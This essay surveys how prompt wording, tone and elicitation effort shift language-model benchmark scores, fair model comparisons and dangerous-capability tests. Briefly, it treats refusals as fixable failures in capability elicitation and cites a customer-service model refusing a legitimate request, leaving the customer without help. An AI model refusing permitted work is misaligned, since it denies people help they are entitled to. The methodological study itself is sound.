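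GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with "Please" on one question, and 63 points more often with "I order you" on another. These are the most extreme of 198 questions, but with 100 runs per prompt, chance can't explain gaps this large. Over the whole test, the differences nearly cancelled out. If a question counts as passed when most of the 100 answers are right, GPT-4o passed about 4 points more questions with "I order you", which could be chance, and GPT-4o-mini passed 6.6 points more with "Please". So the results don't show that either phrase is better for both models, even though they are from the same family. Testing both phrases on a single question may show a large, repeatable difference that doesn't predict which will work better on the next question.

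The format instruction had a clearer effect. It raised the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 runs by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The share answered correctly in most runs hardly changed, so the instruction seems to have made correct answers more consistent without helping the models solve more questions. Scoring may account for part of the gain, because a single unreadable reply keeps a question from counting as correct in all 100 runs.

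At the strictest standard, which requires a correct answer in all 100 runs, GPT-4o got about 30% of questions right. Meincke and colleagues also conclude that this barely beats guessing, since a guess is right 25% of the time. But 25% is the wrong comparison, because a model that guessed afresh in each run would almost never get a question right 100 times in a row.

Expert roles have a similarly weak record. A 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues tested six models and found that personas had no significant effect in most cases (cited in Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026, *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*). That fits the chemistry results above, where telling a model that it had a doctorate added three points at most.

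### Does rudeness help?

In the well-known study *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) of Pennsylvania State University had ChatGPT's Deep Research feature write 50 multiple-choice questions with an answer key. They put each question to GPT-4o in five tones, from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", and ran each version ten times. Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones.

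That gap is two questions out of 50. Dobariya and Kumar compared the averages of the ten runs and obtained very small p-values, but repeated runs don't add questions. Suppose the rude opening pushes GPT-4o towards the right answer on two questions where it was nearly undecided. Every run will then show the same gain, and each further run will make it look more certain. Another 50 questions might include two where the rude opening pushes GPT-4o towards a wrong answer. The p-values therefore indicate that the gap would probably recur on these 50 questions, but they provide very little evidence about other questions.

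In fact it didn't recur even on these. Dobariya and Kumar (2026) ran the questions again in February 2026 for a follow-up, also called *Mind Your Tone*:

| GPT-4o's accuracy | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 80.8% | 81.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% | 84.8% |
| February 2026 | 82.2% | 81.8% | 80.4% | 80.6% | 82.6% |

The advantage of very rude over very polite prompts shrank from 4.0 points in 2025 to 0.4 in 2026. Neutral prompts did significantly better than very polite ones in 2025 and significantly worse in 2026. OpenAI may have changed the hosted model in between, in which case the advice on tone went out of date within months. Errors in the answer key probably don't explain the change, because GPT-5-nano's answers matched it more than 99% of the time under every tone.

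#### Other models and more questions

The follow-up also used 570 MMLU questions, four models and two more tones, flattery and threats. In July 2026, a third paper, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), reused the questions and models with new wordings for all seven tones and added an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows the best and worst tone for each model and the gap between them.

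| Model | May 2026: best and worst | Gap | July 2026: best and worst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | neutral, threatening | 2.1 points | rude, neutral | 1.2 points |
| GPT-5-nano | neutral, threatening | 11.1 points | very rude, polite | 0.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | threatening, neutral | 1.3 points | neutral, rude | 2.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | polite, sycophantic | 12.5 points | neutral, rude | 3.0 points |

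No model kept its best tone from one paper to the next. The neutral tone went from best to worst for GPT-4o and from worst to best for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two large gaps mostly disappeared. In May, Dobariya and Kumar suggested that threats diverted GPT-5-nano's effort from the problem to safety checks, though they called their account of such "reasoning modes" speculative. In July, with a differently worded threat and room to reason, GPT-5-nano did slightly better under threat than under the neutral prompt, so the drop in May wasn't a general response to threats.

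An independent test gives weak evidence that polite prompts work better. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six subjects, using openings from the first Penn State study. They calculated uncertainty over questions instead of runs, which avoids the earlier mistake. Only 4 of their 54 single-subject comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

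When Cai and colleagues pool the subjects into sciences and humanities, the effects shrink and, they say, largely fade. However, 3 of the 18 pooled comparisons are significant, all showing lower scores with very rude prompts. Llama 4 Scout, for example, scored 1.9 points lower on the humanities questions with very rude prompts than with neutral ones. It is plausible that rudeness slightly lowers some models' scores, but not that it generally raises them.

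#### Tone and computing cost

The July paper is mainly about cost, since companies usually charge for each token a model writes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 1,222 tokens per answer after the neutral opening and 2,195 after the polite one, an increase of 80%. Kumar and Dobariya report this as a variation of 44.3% because they divide the difference by the longer length. For GPT-4o, the corresponding range was 223 to 291 tokens.

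The prompts differed in their instructions as well as their tone. The rude opening told the model not to "give any extra text", and the very rude one asked for an answer "without any useless commentary". The neutral opening requested "the single letter" of the correct option, while the polite one asked the model to evaluate the question "carefully". A polite request for a short answer might save as many tokens, but the study included no such prompt.

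In Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Fortune* article *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (2026), Kumar says that rude and threatening language produces shorter replies and polite language longer ones. That describes the two OpenAI models fairly well. But Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its longest replies to threats, and Flash Lite wrote 35% more after the rude opening than after the neutral one. According to the article, most users can no longer choose GPT-4o, the model the original advice was based on.

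### Moving a tuned prompt to another model

Automatic prompt optimisation, which Kolbeinsson and colleagues used for tasks on patient records, changes a prompt much more than adjusting its tone does. The resulting prompt suits the model that answered the example questions used in tuning, and researchers can test how general it is by giving it to a different model.

*No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3 for five reasoning tasks and then tested them on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. The tuned prompts usually beat the starting prompts on those models too, but by less than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse.

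*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) has the clearest figures on how much of the gain from a prompt remains when it is used with another model. For each of four models, the researchers turned the model's written reasoning into a prompt of general advice. They then tested every model with all four prompts and measured the gain on problems they had kept out of the tuning.

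| Task | Gain with own prompt | Gain with another model's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which error a program raises | 6.0 points | 4.4 points |
| Solving programming problems | 3.6 points | 2.7 points |
| Working out a program's input | 3.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Working out a program's output | 0.8 points | −0.7 points |

About three quarters of the gain carried over on the first two tasks, and none of it did on the other two. One explanation is that a tuned prompt mixes facts about the task with corrections for errors that one model tends to make. A fact about when a program raises a certain error could help any model that lacks it, while a reminder not to skip a step helps only a model that tends to skip it.

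*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) interprets its results in the second way. It tuned system prompts for a test of whether one text follows from another, where a prompt may have few new facts to supply. Giving a model another model's prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, and about 90% of answers stayed the same.

Prompts transferred better on chess puzzles. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), moving a prompt from one model to another raised accuracy in 31 of 49 cases, lowered it in 16 and made no difference in two. A prompt tuned on a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%. A borrowed prompt was therefore more likely to help than hurt in this test, but users could not tell from the prompt itself which it would do.

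Transfer can also fail completely. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened few-shot prompts as far as possible while keeping them working on one model. Most of the shortened prompts also worked on the other models, but one made for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five. Presumably the shortening had removed text that only the other models needed.

*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) searched for sets of system prompts that make a model's creative writing more varied. Sets found on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave Qwen3-1.7B about two thirds of the gain in variety that it got from a set found on Qwen3-1.7B itself. The experiment covers one dataset and one search per source model, so the exact fraction may not hold elsewhere.

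### What reasoning models have changed

Chain-of-thought prompting was once the most dependable technique, but later work found less benefit. According to the list by Ariel and colleagues, the second Wharton report concluded that the technique helps models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but does almost nothing for dedicated reasoning models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) also found only marginal gains in models already optimised for reasoning. Medprompt, a medical prompt, similarly lost most of its value.

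A small gain from chain-of-thought does not show that written reasoning has stopped helping. Ariel and colleagues point out that studies measure this gain against a direct answer, and that many models reason in writing even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. They therefore obtained direct answers in two ways. They either asked for the final answer without any working, or wrote the opening of the answer for the model and stopped it after at most 16 further tokens, which left no room to reason.

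The difference was large for Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of their 36 models, which they ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 competition mathematics problems, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested direct answers and by 16.0 points over the forced ones. The reason is that Qwen4-Max had replied at length to 79% of the problems when asked for the answer alone. If those long replies were as good as chain-of-thought, only the remaining 21% of problems could still benefit from the request:

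(1 − 0.79) × 16.0 = 3.4 points

This is close to the 2.7 points measured. The words "Let's think step by step" therefore added about 3 points for a user, while working through the problem added far more. The 16 points may not all be due to reasoning, since cutting a reply short can disturb a model in other ways. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default and reject requests to switch reasoning off, so the old instruction adds little.

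#### Solved examples

The same mechanism can make few-shot examples harmful when a model is able to reason at length, even if they help when it isn't. Ariel and colleagues put five school mathematics questions, each followed by only its answer, before the real question. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points when the models were free to reply at length, but rose by 2.9 points when they had to answer at once. The models imitated the short answers in the examples, so the share of long replies dropped from 44% to 4%.

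Examples that show the reasoning can also reduce accuracy. *Soft Guidance* found a significant drop when reasoning models were given worked examples taken from the test datasets. It suggests that when a model can already reason, having to adapt to the style and format of the examples distracts it from the problem.

Results in programming are more favourable to examples. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models from three families on 195 Python functions. The table gives the average number of functions solved over three runs with a plain request, and how each technique changed that number. The prompt for the last column combined worked examples, deliberately wrong explanations and a request to reason step by step.

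| Model | Plain request | Two examples | Step by step | Right and wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that newer GPT models gain less from prompting techniques than older ones, while Qwen models continue to benefit substantially. The counts only partly support this. Two examples helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, but the prompt with right and wrong explanations helped GPT-4o slightly more. With the two examples, Qwen2.5 gained fewer than two functions and Qwen2 lost four, so the older Qwen model showed no benefit that could continue. None of these models is newer than 2024.

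The pattern across the columns is more consistent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only Mistral 7B, while both kinds of prompt with examples helped every model except Qwen2. Each example here shows what the function should return for a given input, which a short description may leave unclear. Even a model that reasons well can't work out an unstated requirement. The airline policy helped GPT-4o so much in the customer-service test for the same reason, and a better model would still need such information.

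## What makes a comparison between models fair?

A prompt tuned on one model usually helps other models less, so giving every model the same prompt does not necessarily treat them equally. If each model gets its own prompt, the result depends on how much effort went into finding that prompt. Researchers use four main rules for choosing prompts, and each suits a different question.

| Rule | Question it answers |
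|---|---|
| The same prompt for every model | Which model does best for someone who writes this prompt and doesn't adapt it? |
| The best prompt found for each model with equal effort | Which model would do a job best after a developer has tuned the prompt? |
| The average over many prompts | Which model does best in typical use, when people word their requests differently? |
| The prompt each developer recommends | How well does each product work when people follow its maker's advice? |

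A ranking can be correct under one rule and still mislead a reader who has another question in mind.

### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 with a headline score of 90.04% on MMLU. The company's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), compares this with 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for GPT-4, the best earlier model, although the two models had answered in different ways.

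GPT-4's 86.4% came from a prompt with five solved examples. For Gemini Ultra's 90.04%, the model wrote 32 chains of reasoning per question. If enough of them agreed, their shared answer counted. Otherwise the method fell back on the answer the model gave without written reasoning. Google set the level of agreement required for each model on separate validation questions. The report also contains scores for both models under the same methods:

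| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples (GPT-4's score as previously reported) | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Most likely answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 points |
| 32 chains of reasoning, no fallback | 85.0% | about 87% | GPT-4 by about 2 points |
| 32 chains of reasoning with fallback | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra by 2.75 points |

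Gemini Ultra led only under the last method, where the fallback added five points to its score and almost nothing to GPT-4's. In one sense that comparison is fair, since both models got the same procedure, each with its own threshold. However, the report presents the procedure as the one that gave Gemini Ultra its highest accuracy, and Google did not report a similar search for a method that suited GPT-4.

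Microsoft, which had a close partnership with OpenAI, carried out such a search within days. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reports 90.10% for GPT-4 with Medprompt+, an extension of the elaborate medical prompt described earlier. The original Medprompt scored 89.1% combining five calls to the model and 89.56% combining 20. GPT-4's final lead over Gemini Ultra was 0.06 points, or about eight of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, which is too small to mean anything. Microsoft took Gemini Ultra's score from Google, so Gemini Ultra was not tested with Medprompt+. Each company had shown that its preferred model came first under a method that suited it.

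### One prompt for every model

Giving every model the same prompt is cheap and easy for others to repeat, and it prevents developers from gaining an advantage by searching longer for a better prompt. There is also an argument of principle. HELM, a widely used collection of tests from Stanford University, chose simple, generic prompts on the grounds that models should work without "model-specific incantations".

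To see how much this choice mattered, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, kept HELM's scoring and changed the prompts. They ran six models on seven tests with five kinds of prompt: HELM's own, the same instruction in a new layout, that layout with a request to reason step by step, and the prompts produced by two automatic search methods. With the best prompt for each model, scores rose by about 6 points on average and the rankings changed on five of the seven tests.

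On MedCalc-Bench, where models calculate a medical value from a patient's notes, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0% with HELM's prompt. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, o3-mini scored 34.2% and Claude scored 35.3%. Since o3-mini is a reasoning model, it was probably the only one of the two that did the calculation in steps under HELM's prompt. The 13-point gap is real for someone who uses that plain prompt, but it doesn't show that Claude was worse at medical calculations.

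Other shared prompts put reasoning models at a disadvantage. In Microsoft's *From Medprompt to o1*, for instance, few-shot examples lowered the performance of o1, an early reasoning model.

### Tuning a prompt for each model

A company that builds a product will usually adapt the prompt to whichever model it buys. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that such a company should compare models after tuning the prompt to each one. The team, from Stanford and the software company SAP, tested five models from 2024 on three public tests and five of SAP's own tasks. GPT-4o revised the instructions for each model in up to 24 steps, using five training examples per step. A revision replaced the old instructions only if it scored higher on up to 100 validation items.

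Across the eight tasks, the average Kendall's τ between the rankings before and after tuning was 0.23. Five models form ten pairs, so about four pairs swapped places on average. When the task was to sort requests to a digital assistant into three categories, the ranking barely changed (τ = 0.95). When the models played a consultant answering questions about SAP's products, about seven of the ten pairs swapped (τ = −0.40).

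Sadjoli and colleagues tuned each prompt only once, which is an important limitation of the experiment. A second tuning run might have ranked the models differently, especially those with similar scores. They also withheld the models' names for confidentiality, which makes the results hard to check.

An equal tuning budget should at least mean the same search method, number of attempts and examples to learn from. Aali and colleagues allowed 16 attempts for one search method and 13 for the other. Their most expensive search cost less than $10, so cost is a poor reason for tuning only one of the models in a comparison.

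Equal budgets still leave room for bias. The starting prompt may already reflect years of experience with one family of models, and a model that writes the revisions, as GPT-4o did here, may produce wording that suits some models more than others. *DSPy* (2023), which introduced the software that Aali and colleagues used, recommends making the search part of the question. Researchers would ask how models compare on a mathematics test "with program P when compiled with strategy S", rather than just how they compare on the test, so readers would know what the ranking depends on.

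### Averages and recommended prompts

Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan say in *Promptception* (2025) that developers often publish best-case results obtained with carefully selected prompts. This claim motivated their study, but their experiments did not measure it. They tested ten multimodal models, which accept images or video as well as text, with 61 prompts on three multiple-choice tests. To limit the influence of unusually good or bad prompts, they reported a trimmed mean for each model, discarding its highest and lowest 10% of scores and averaging the rest.

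MMMU-Pro tests models with questions about images from 30 subjects. With the simplest prompt, which asks directly for the option letter, the open model InternVL2.5-38B scored 59.3% and GPT-4o scored 53.5%. Their trimmed means were 57.9% and 57.8%, a gap of 0.1 points instead of 5.8. Ismithdeen and colleagues found that short prompts like this one worked well for open models, while the two commercial models did better with prompts that let them reason.

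An average describes typical use only if the prompts resemble what people send. One of the 61 prompts tells the model to act as a careless student who misreads questions. That prompt cut the commercial models' accuracy by about half, presumably because they followed the instruction. Another prompt suggests a 25% chance that the answer is A. Trimming removes the most extreme results, but enough odd prompts would still lower the average of a model that follows instructions well.

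For someone deciding whether to buy a product, the developer's recommended prompt is often the natural choice. If the product has a fixed system prompt, the test should include it, since customers can't remove it. However, the developer may have chosen the recommended prompt because it did well on the same test.

*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) covers embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search or group them by meaning. MTEB, a popular set of tests for these models, lets people who submit a model choose its prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tried about 40 prompts on each of 11 tasks with six models. Most models' published scores were above the median of the scores from these trials.

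The researchers call the selective reporting of a favourable prompt "prompt hacking" and stress that it need not be intentional. A score above the median isn't suspicious in itself, because a developer who recommends a prompt should recommend a good one. Such a score misleads readers if the prompt did well by luck or if customers will use a different one. Some published scores were also too low. On three tasks, the BGE models' published scores were near the bottom of the scores the researchers found.

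When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave bge-large its best prompts and left the other models with their defaults, it rose from fifth to third. When they gave one model its best prompts and the others their worst, any of the six could come first, including the one that had been last. Researchers usually control the prompts for every model they compare in a paper, although they can't control their rivals' prompts on a public leaderboard.

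### Why the best of twenty prompts looks too good

Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on one model and publishes the highest score. Every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%, which is what it would score on an endless supply of similar items. With a test of 200 items, the standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.0324, or 3.24 points

Some prompts will score above 70% by luck, and the researcher will pick the luckiest. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

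70 + 1.87 × 3.24 ≈ 76%

In practice, all 20 prompts usually face the same 200 items. If those items happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which doesn't help one prompt beat another. With a correlation of 0.7 between the errors, only 30% of the variance is separate for each prompt, and the expected best score is

70 + 1.87 × 3.24 × √(1 − 0.7) ≈ 73%

A rival model with the same ability, tested under one prompt, would have an expected score of 70% and would seem three points worse.

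Giving both models 20 attempts removes most of this advantage but not always all of it. In *Brittlebench*, the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in most open models' answers, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between prompts. With that correlation, the expected best score in the example is 74.3%. So if two models are equally accurate, the one whose answers depend more on the prompt gains about a point more from the same search.

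Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the prompt on one set of items and then testing it once on another. In the example, the winning prompt's expected score on the new items is 70%, because its earlier lead was luck. If some prompts really are better, the real part of their lead will remain. The researcher must not go back for another prompt after a disappointing final result, since that would make the second set part of the search. Splitting the items makes the estimate less precise. If only 200 items exist and half go to the search, the standard error of the final score rises from 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points.

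The two search methods that Aali and colleagues tried follow this rule, since neither used HELM's test items. But the comparisons under the "best" prompt take each model's highest test score from the five kinds of prompt, which reintroduces a little of the bias. The effect on their main examples is probably small. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points with HELM's prompt, and Claude led by 2.2 points when each model had its best prompt. If the researchers had decided in advance to ask both models for step-by-step reasoning, Claude would have led by 3.5 points.

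Developers can make the same kind of selection with whole models. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites Singh and colleagues' study of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The study found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result.

### The neglected baseline

Researchers who propose a new method or model often tune its prompt carefully but run the baseline, the older system they compare it with, using whatever prompt they find. The unfairness may be unintentional. When their own system fails, they fix the prompt and try again, but they have less reason to study the baseline's failures.

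The averages from the HELM experiment show how misleading a weak baseline can be. Over all models and tests, HELM's own prompt averaged 60.5%, asking for step-by-step reasoning averaged 66.2%, and the automatic search methods averaged 66.3%. A paper could truthfully report that automatic search gained 5.8 points over HELM's prompt, even though it gained only 0.1 points over step-by-step reasoning. Search helped some individual models more, such as the small Qwen3-4B, whose score rose from 59.0% with step-by-step reasoning to 60.4% with the better search method.

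Google's 2023 report contains a similar mismatch for Gemini Pro, a smaller model than Gemini Ultra. Its table compares Gemini Pro's 79.13% on MMLU, obtained from eight chains of reasoning with the fallback, with 70% for GPT-3.5, obtained with five solved examples. When Gemini Pro was also given five solved examples, it scored 71.8%, which reduces its lead from about nine points to 1.8. An outside test, *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), then found Gemini Pro slightly behind GPT-3.5 Turbo and unusually likely to choose option D. That test may have used a different version of either model, so it doesn't prove that Google's result was wrong, but it does show that the order of the two models was far less certain than a nine-point gap suggests.

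To avoid this problem, authors can tune the baseline as many times as their own method, and on the same items. They should also include the simplest strong alternative, which in the HELM experiment was a prompt with one added request for reasoning.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

Some tests assess whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. For these tests, the average result over ordinary prompts is the wrong measure. Suppose a model fails under 99 of 100 prompts and succeeds every time under the other. People who pick a prompt at random succeed 1% of the time, but an attacker who finds the working prompt succeeds every time and can share it with others.

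One repeatable success in such a test shows that the model has the ability, while a failure shows only that the testers did not bring it out. Weak elicitation therefore makes a model look safer than it is. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that elicitation can improve performance as much as training a model with five to twenty times more computing power. The institute also considers how much skill and computing power different kinds of attacker would have, since success with a method that only a large laboratory could use is little evidence of what a lone criminal could do.

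METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, recommends in its example guidelines that testers first improve the prompts, tools and sometimes the model itself on development tasks, then measure the result on separate test tasks. If the model does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, they should suspect that they have fitted their methods too closely to the development tasks.

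The guidelines treat some failures as "spurious", including refusals and simple formatting errors. Testers may fix these, even during the final test, or count the run as a success, because an attacker could probably fix them easily. Reasoning mistakes with no obvious fix still count as failures. METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. A companion report from METR (2024) suggests adding a safety margin for abilities that better methods might bring out later, for example after someone steals the model.

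When a claim is about ordinary reliability, a failure should count even if an expert could have avoided it with another prompt. If a customer-service model refuses a legitimate request, for example, the customer goes without help. Weeks of prompt tuning would make the model look more reliable than it is for customers who write their own messages. The exception is tuning that the company will put into the product, such as a better system prompt, because every customer benefits from it.

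The European Union's code of practice for AI reflects the stricter standard for dangerous abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which may include prompt engineering, tools and extra training. Their methods must match both the abilities of likely attackers and how people are expected to use the model.

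The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, also compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The practices it lists include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. These disclosures show how much computation went into a test but not how the prompts were worded or how many the developer tried, so an outsider can't judge from them whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a poor search for prompts.

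## How many prompts and repeated runs are enough?

If a model's accuracy varies by about three points between prompts, ten prompts are usually enough to estimate its average on a test of a few hundred questions. Beyond ten prompts, the number of questions limits precision more than the number of prompts does. Finding the best prompt, describing the worst ones, and judging a model's reliability on a single question all require more data.

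### Choosing and running the prompts

Researchers first have to decide which prompts the result should apply to. For a benchmark, these might be all the instructions that another researcher could reasonably have written. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires the prompt variants to have the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method.

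In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) defined their prompts more loosely. They ran nine open models under ten prompts, some of which asked for step-by-step reasoning, while one demanded "only a single letter". On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy ranged from 54.8% to 68.3% across all ten prompts, and from 63.6% to 68.3% without the single-letter prompt. They called the drop in accuracy with that prompt curious and left the prompt out of their later analysis. The drop probably occurred because the prompt discouraged reasoning on a test where reasoning helps. Under Messing's rule, they would have excluded the prompt before seeing any results.

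The next step is to sample prompts from the chosen population. Software can list every combination of option label, separator and option order and pick some at random, but someone has to write the paraphrases. Kishore (2026) recommends six to ten paraphrases in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using LLMs to rate language learners' writing, and warns that near-identical ones hide the variation a study is meant to measure.

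Someone then has to check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Kishore recommends that two experts do this before data collection. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that the check may be unnecessary, because removing faulty paraphrases noticeably changed their model rankings on only one task. But they used about 200 paraphrases per task, so each faulty one had little effect on the average, whereas in a set of ten it would contribute a tenth.

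Every prompt should be run on the same items, or one may look better only because its items were easier. At least some prompts also need repeated runs, to measure random variation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) used three.

### Summarising the scores

Mizrahi and colleagues propose three summary measures. If sᵢ is a model's score under prompt i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the number of prompts, then

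Best = max sᵢ

Average = (1/K) Σ sᵢ

Combined = Best × (1 − (Best − Average))

The best score suits a developer who can build one fixed template into a product, and the average suits a company presenting a new general model. The combined measure suits someone who is choosing a model for many applications or for a chatbot and needs both peak performance and robustness.

On a task of finding rhyming words, Falcon-7B's best score was 0.74 and its average was 0.17, which gives a combined score of 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32. A model that scored 0.40 under every prompt would have a combined score of 0.40. Falcon would still be the better choice for a developer who could always use its best prompt.

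The combined measure can fall when a model's best score rises. If the average score is 0.50, the measure is 0.56 when the best score is 0.75 but only 0.54 when the best score is 0.90, because the penalty for the wider gap between best and average outweighs the gain. Readers therefore need the best and average scores as well.

The best score is the hardest of the three to estimate. Choosing a prompt by its score on the test items inflates that score, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen prompt on new items. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed with the evaluation conditions, especially when the budget was small. It suggests ranking prompts by the lower end of each score's confidence interval, which favours prompts that are reliably good over those that may have scored well by chance.

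#### Agreement between answers

Nalbandyan and colleagues add a consistency rate, the share of pairs of answers to the same question that agree, averaged over questions. If a model answers A under eight prompts and B under two, 29 of the 45 pairs agree (28 on A and one on B), for a rate of 64%. Like the index of Chatterjee and colleagues, this measure needs no answer key. For MMLU-Pro, the table compares agreement across prompts with agreement across five runs of one prompt at temperature 0.7.

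| | Different prompts | Repeated runs of one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79.8% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 70.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.1% | 92.5% |

For the three large models, changing the prompt changed the answers only slightly more than rerunning the same prompt did. Qwen2-7B almost always gave the same answer when a prompt was rerun, but often gave a different one when the prompt changed. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy stayed within 1.5 points across the five runs, although a quarter of the pairs of answers disagreed.

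### Items, prompts and runs

The three kinds of variation that Biderman and colleagues distinguish, between items, prompts and runs, all add to the uncertainty of an average score.

Suppose a model gets 70% of 200 items right, and its accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across prompts. The standard error from the choice of items is 3.24 points, as in the earlier example of a search through 20 prompts.

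Independent errors combine by adding their squares. With one prompt, the total is

√(3.24² + 3²) = 4.4 points

Averaging over ten prompts divides the square of the prompt error by ten:

√(3.24² + 3²/10) = 3.4 points

| Prompts | Items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 200 | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 200 | 3.3 points |
| 1 | 800 | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 800 | 1.9 points |

Going from ten prompts to a hundred barely reduces the total error, because the error from using a limited number of items remains. With a single prompt, an error of 3 points would remain even with an unlimited number of items.

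#### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats the items and prompts as independent random samples and assumes that the 3 points reflect only real differences between prompts. A standard deviation computed from observed scores also includes some random variation, so researchers who use it without correction count part of the error twice.

The calculation also assumes that extra prompts do nothing to reduce the item error. In fact they reduce it somewhat, because some answers change with the wording or from run to run, and averaging smooths out those changes. A fuller formula, in the style of the one Messing uses, gives each source its own variance:

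error² = σ²(items)/N + σ²(prompts)/K + σ²(items × prompts)/(NK) + σ²(runs)/(NKR)

N is the number of items, K the number of prompts and R the number of runs for each combination. The third term accounts for prompts that help on some items and hurt on others. If half the variance in single answers comes from wording and reruns, as Romanou and colleagues found for most open models, the error with ten prompts is about 2.6 points instead of 3.4, and it would still be 2.3 points with unlimited prompts.

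The item error matters only if the claim extends to other questions of the same kind. If the claim covers only these 200 questions, there is no item error, and the remaining error is 3 points with one prompt or 0.9 with ten. Messing notes that a 2026 publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes the same distinction, between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

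Estimating the spread of scores across prompts takes more prompts than estimating the average. If four prompts give a standard deviation of 3 points and the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.7 to 11.2 points. If ten prompts give the same standard deviation, the interval runs from 2.1 to 5.5 points.

#### When reruns help

Repeated runs shrink only the last term of the formula, and extra items or prompts shrink that term too, so reruns are usually a poor way to make an average more precise. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the correlation between repeated results on the same item in a programming test and found values from 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the model. Even unlimited reruns can reduce the standard error only to its original size multiplied by the square root of that correlation, which is 77%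 of the original for a correlation of 0.59 and 97% for 0.95.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes about 1% of the variance in its scores to repeated runs and leaves about a quarter unexplained. The 1% appears to cover only shifts that affect a whole run. Changes in a model's answer to a single question from one run to the next would fall into the unexplained quarter, so the 1% understates how much individual answers vary.

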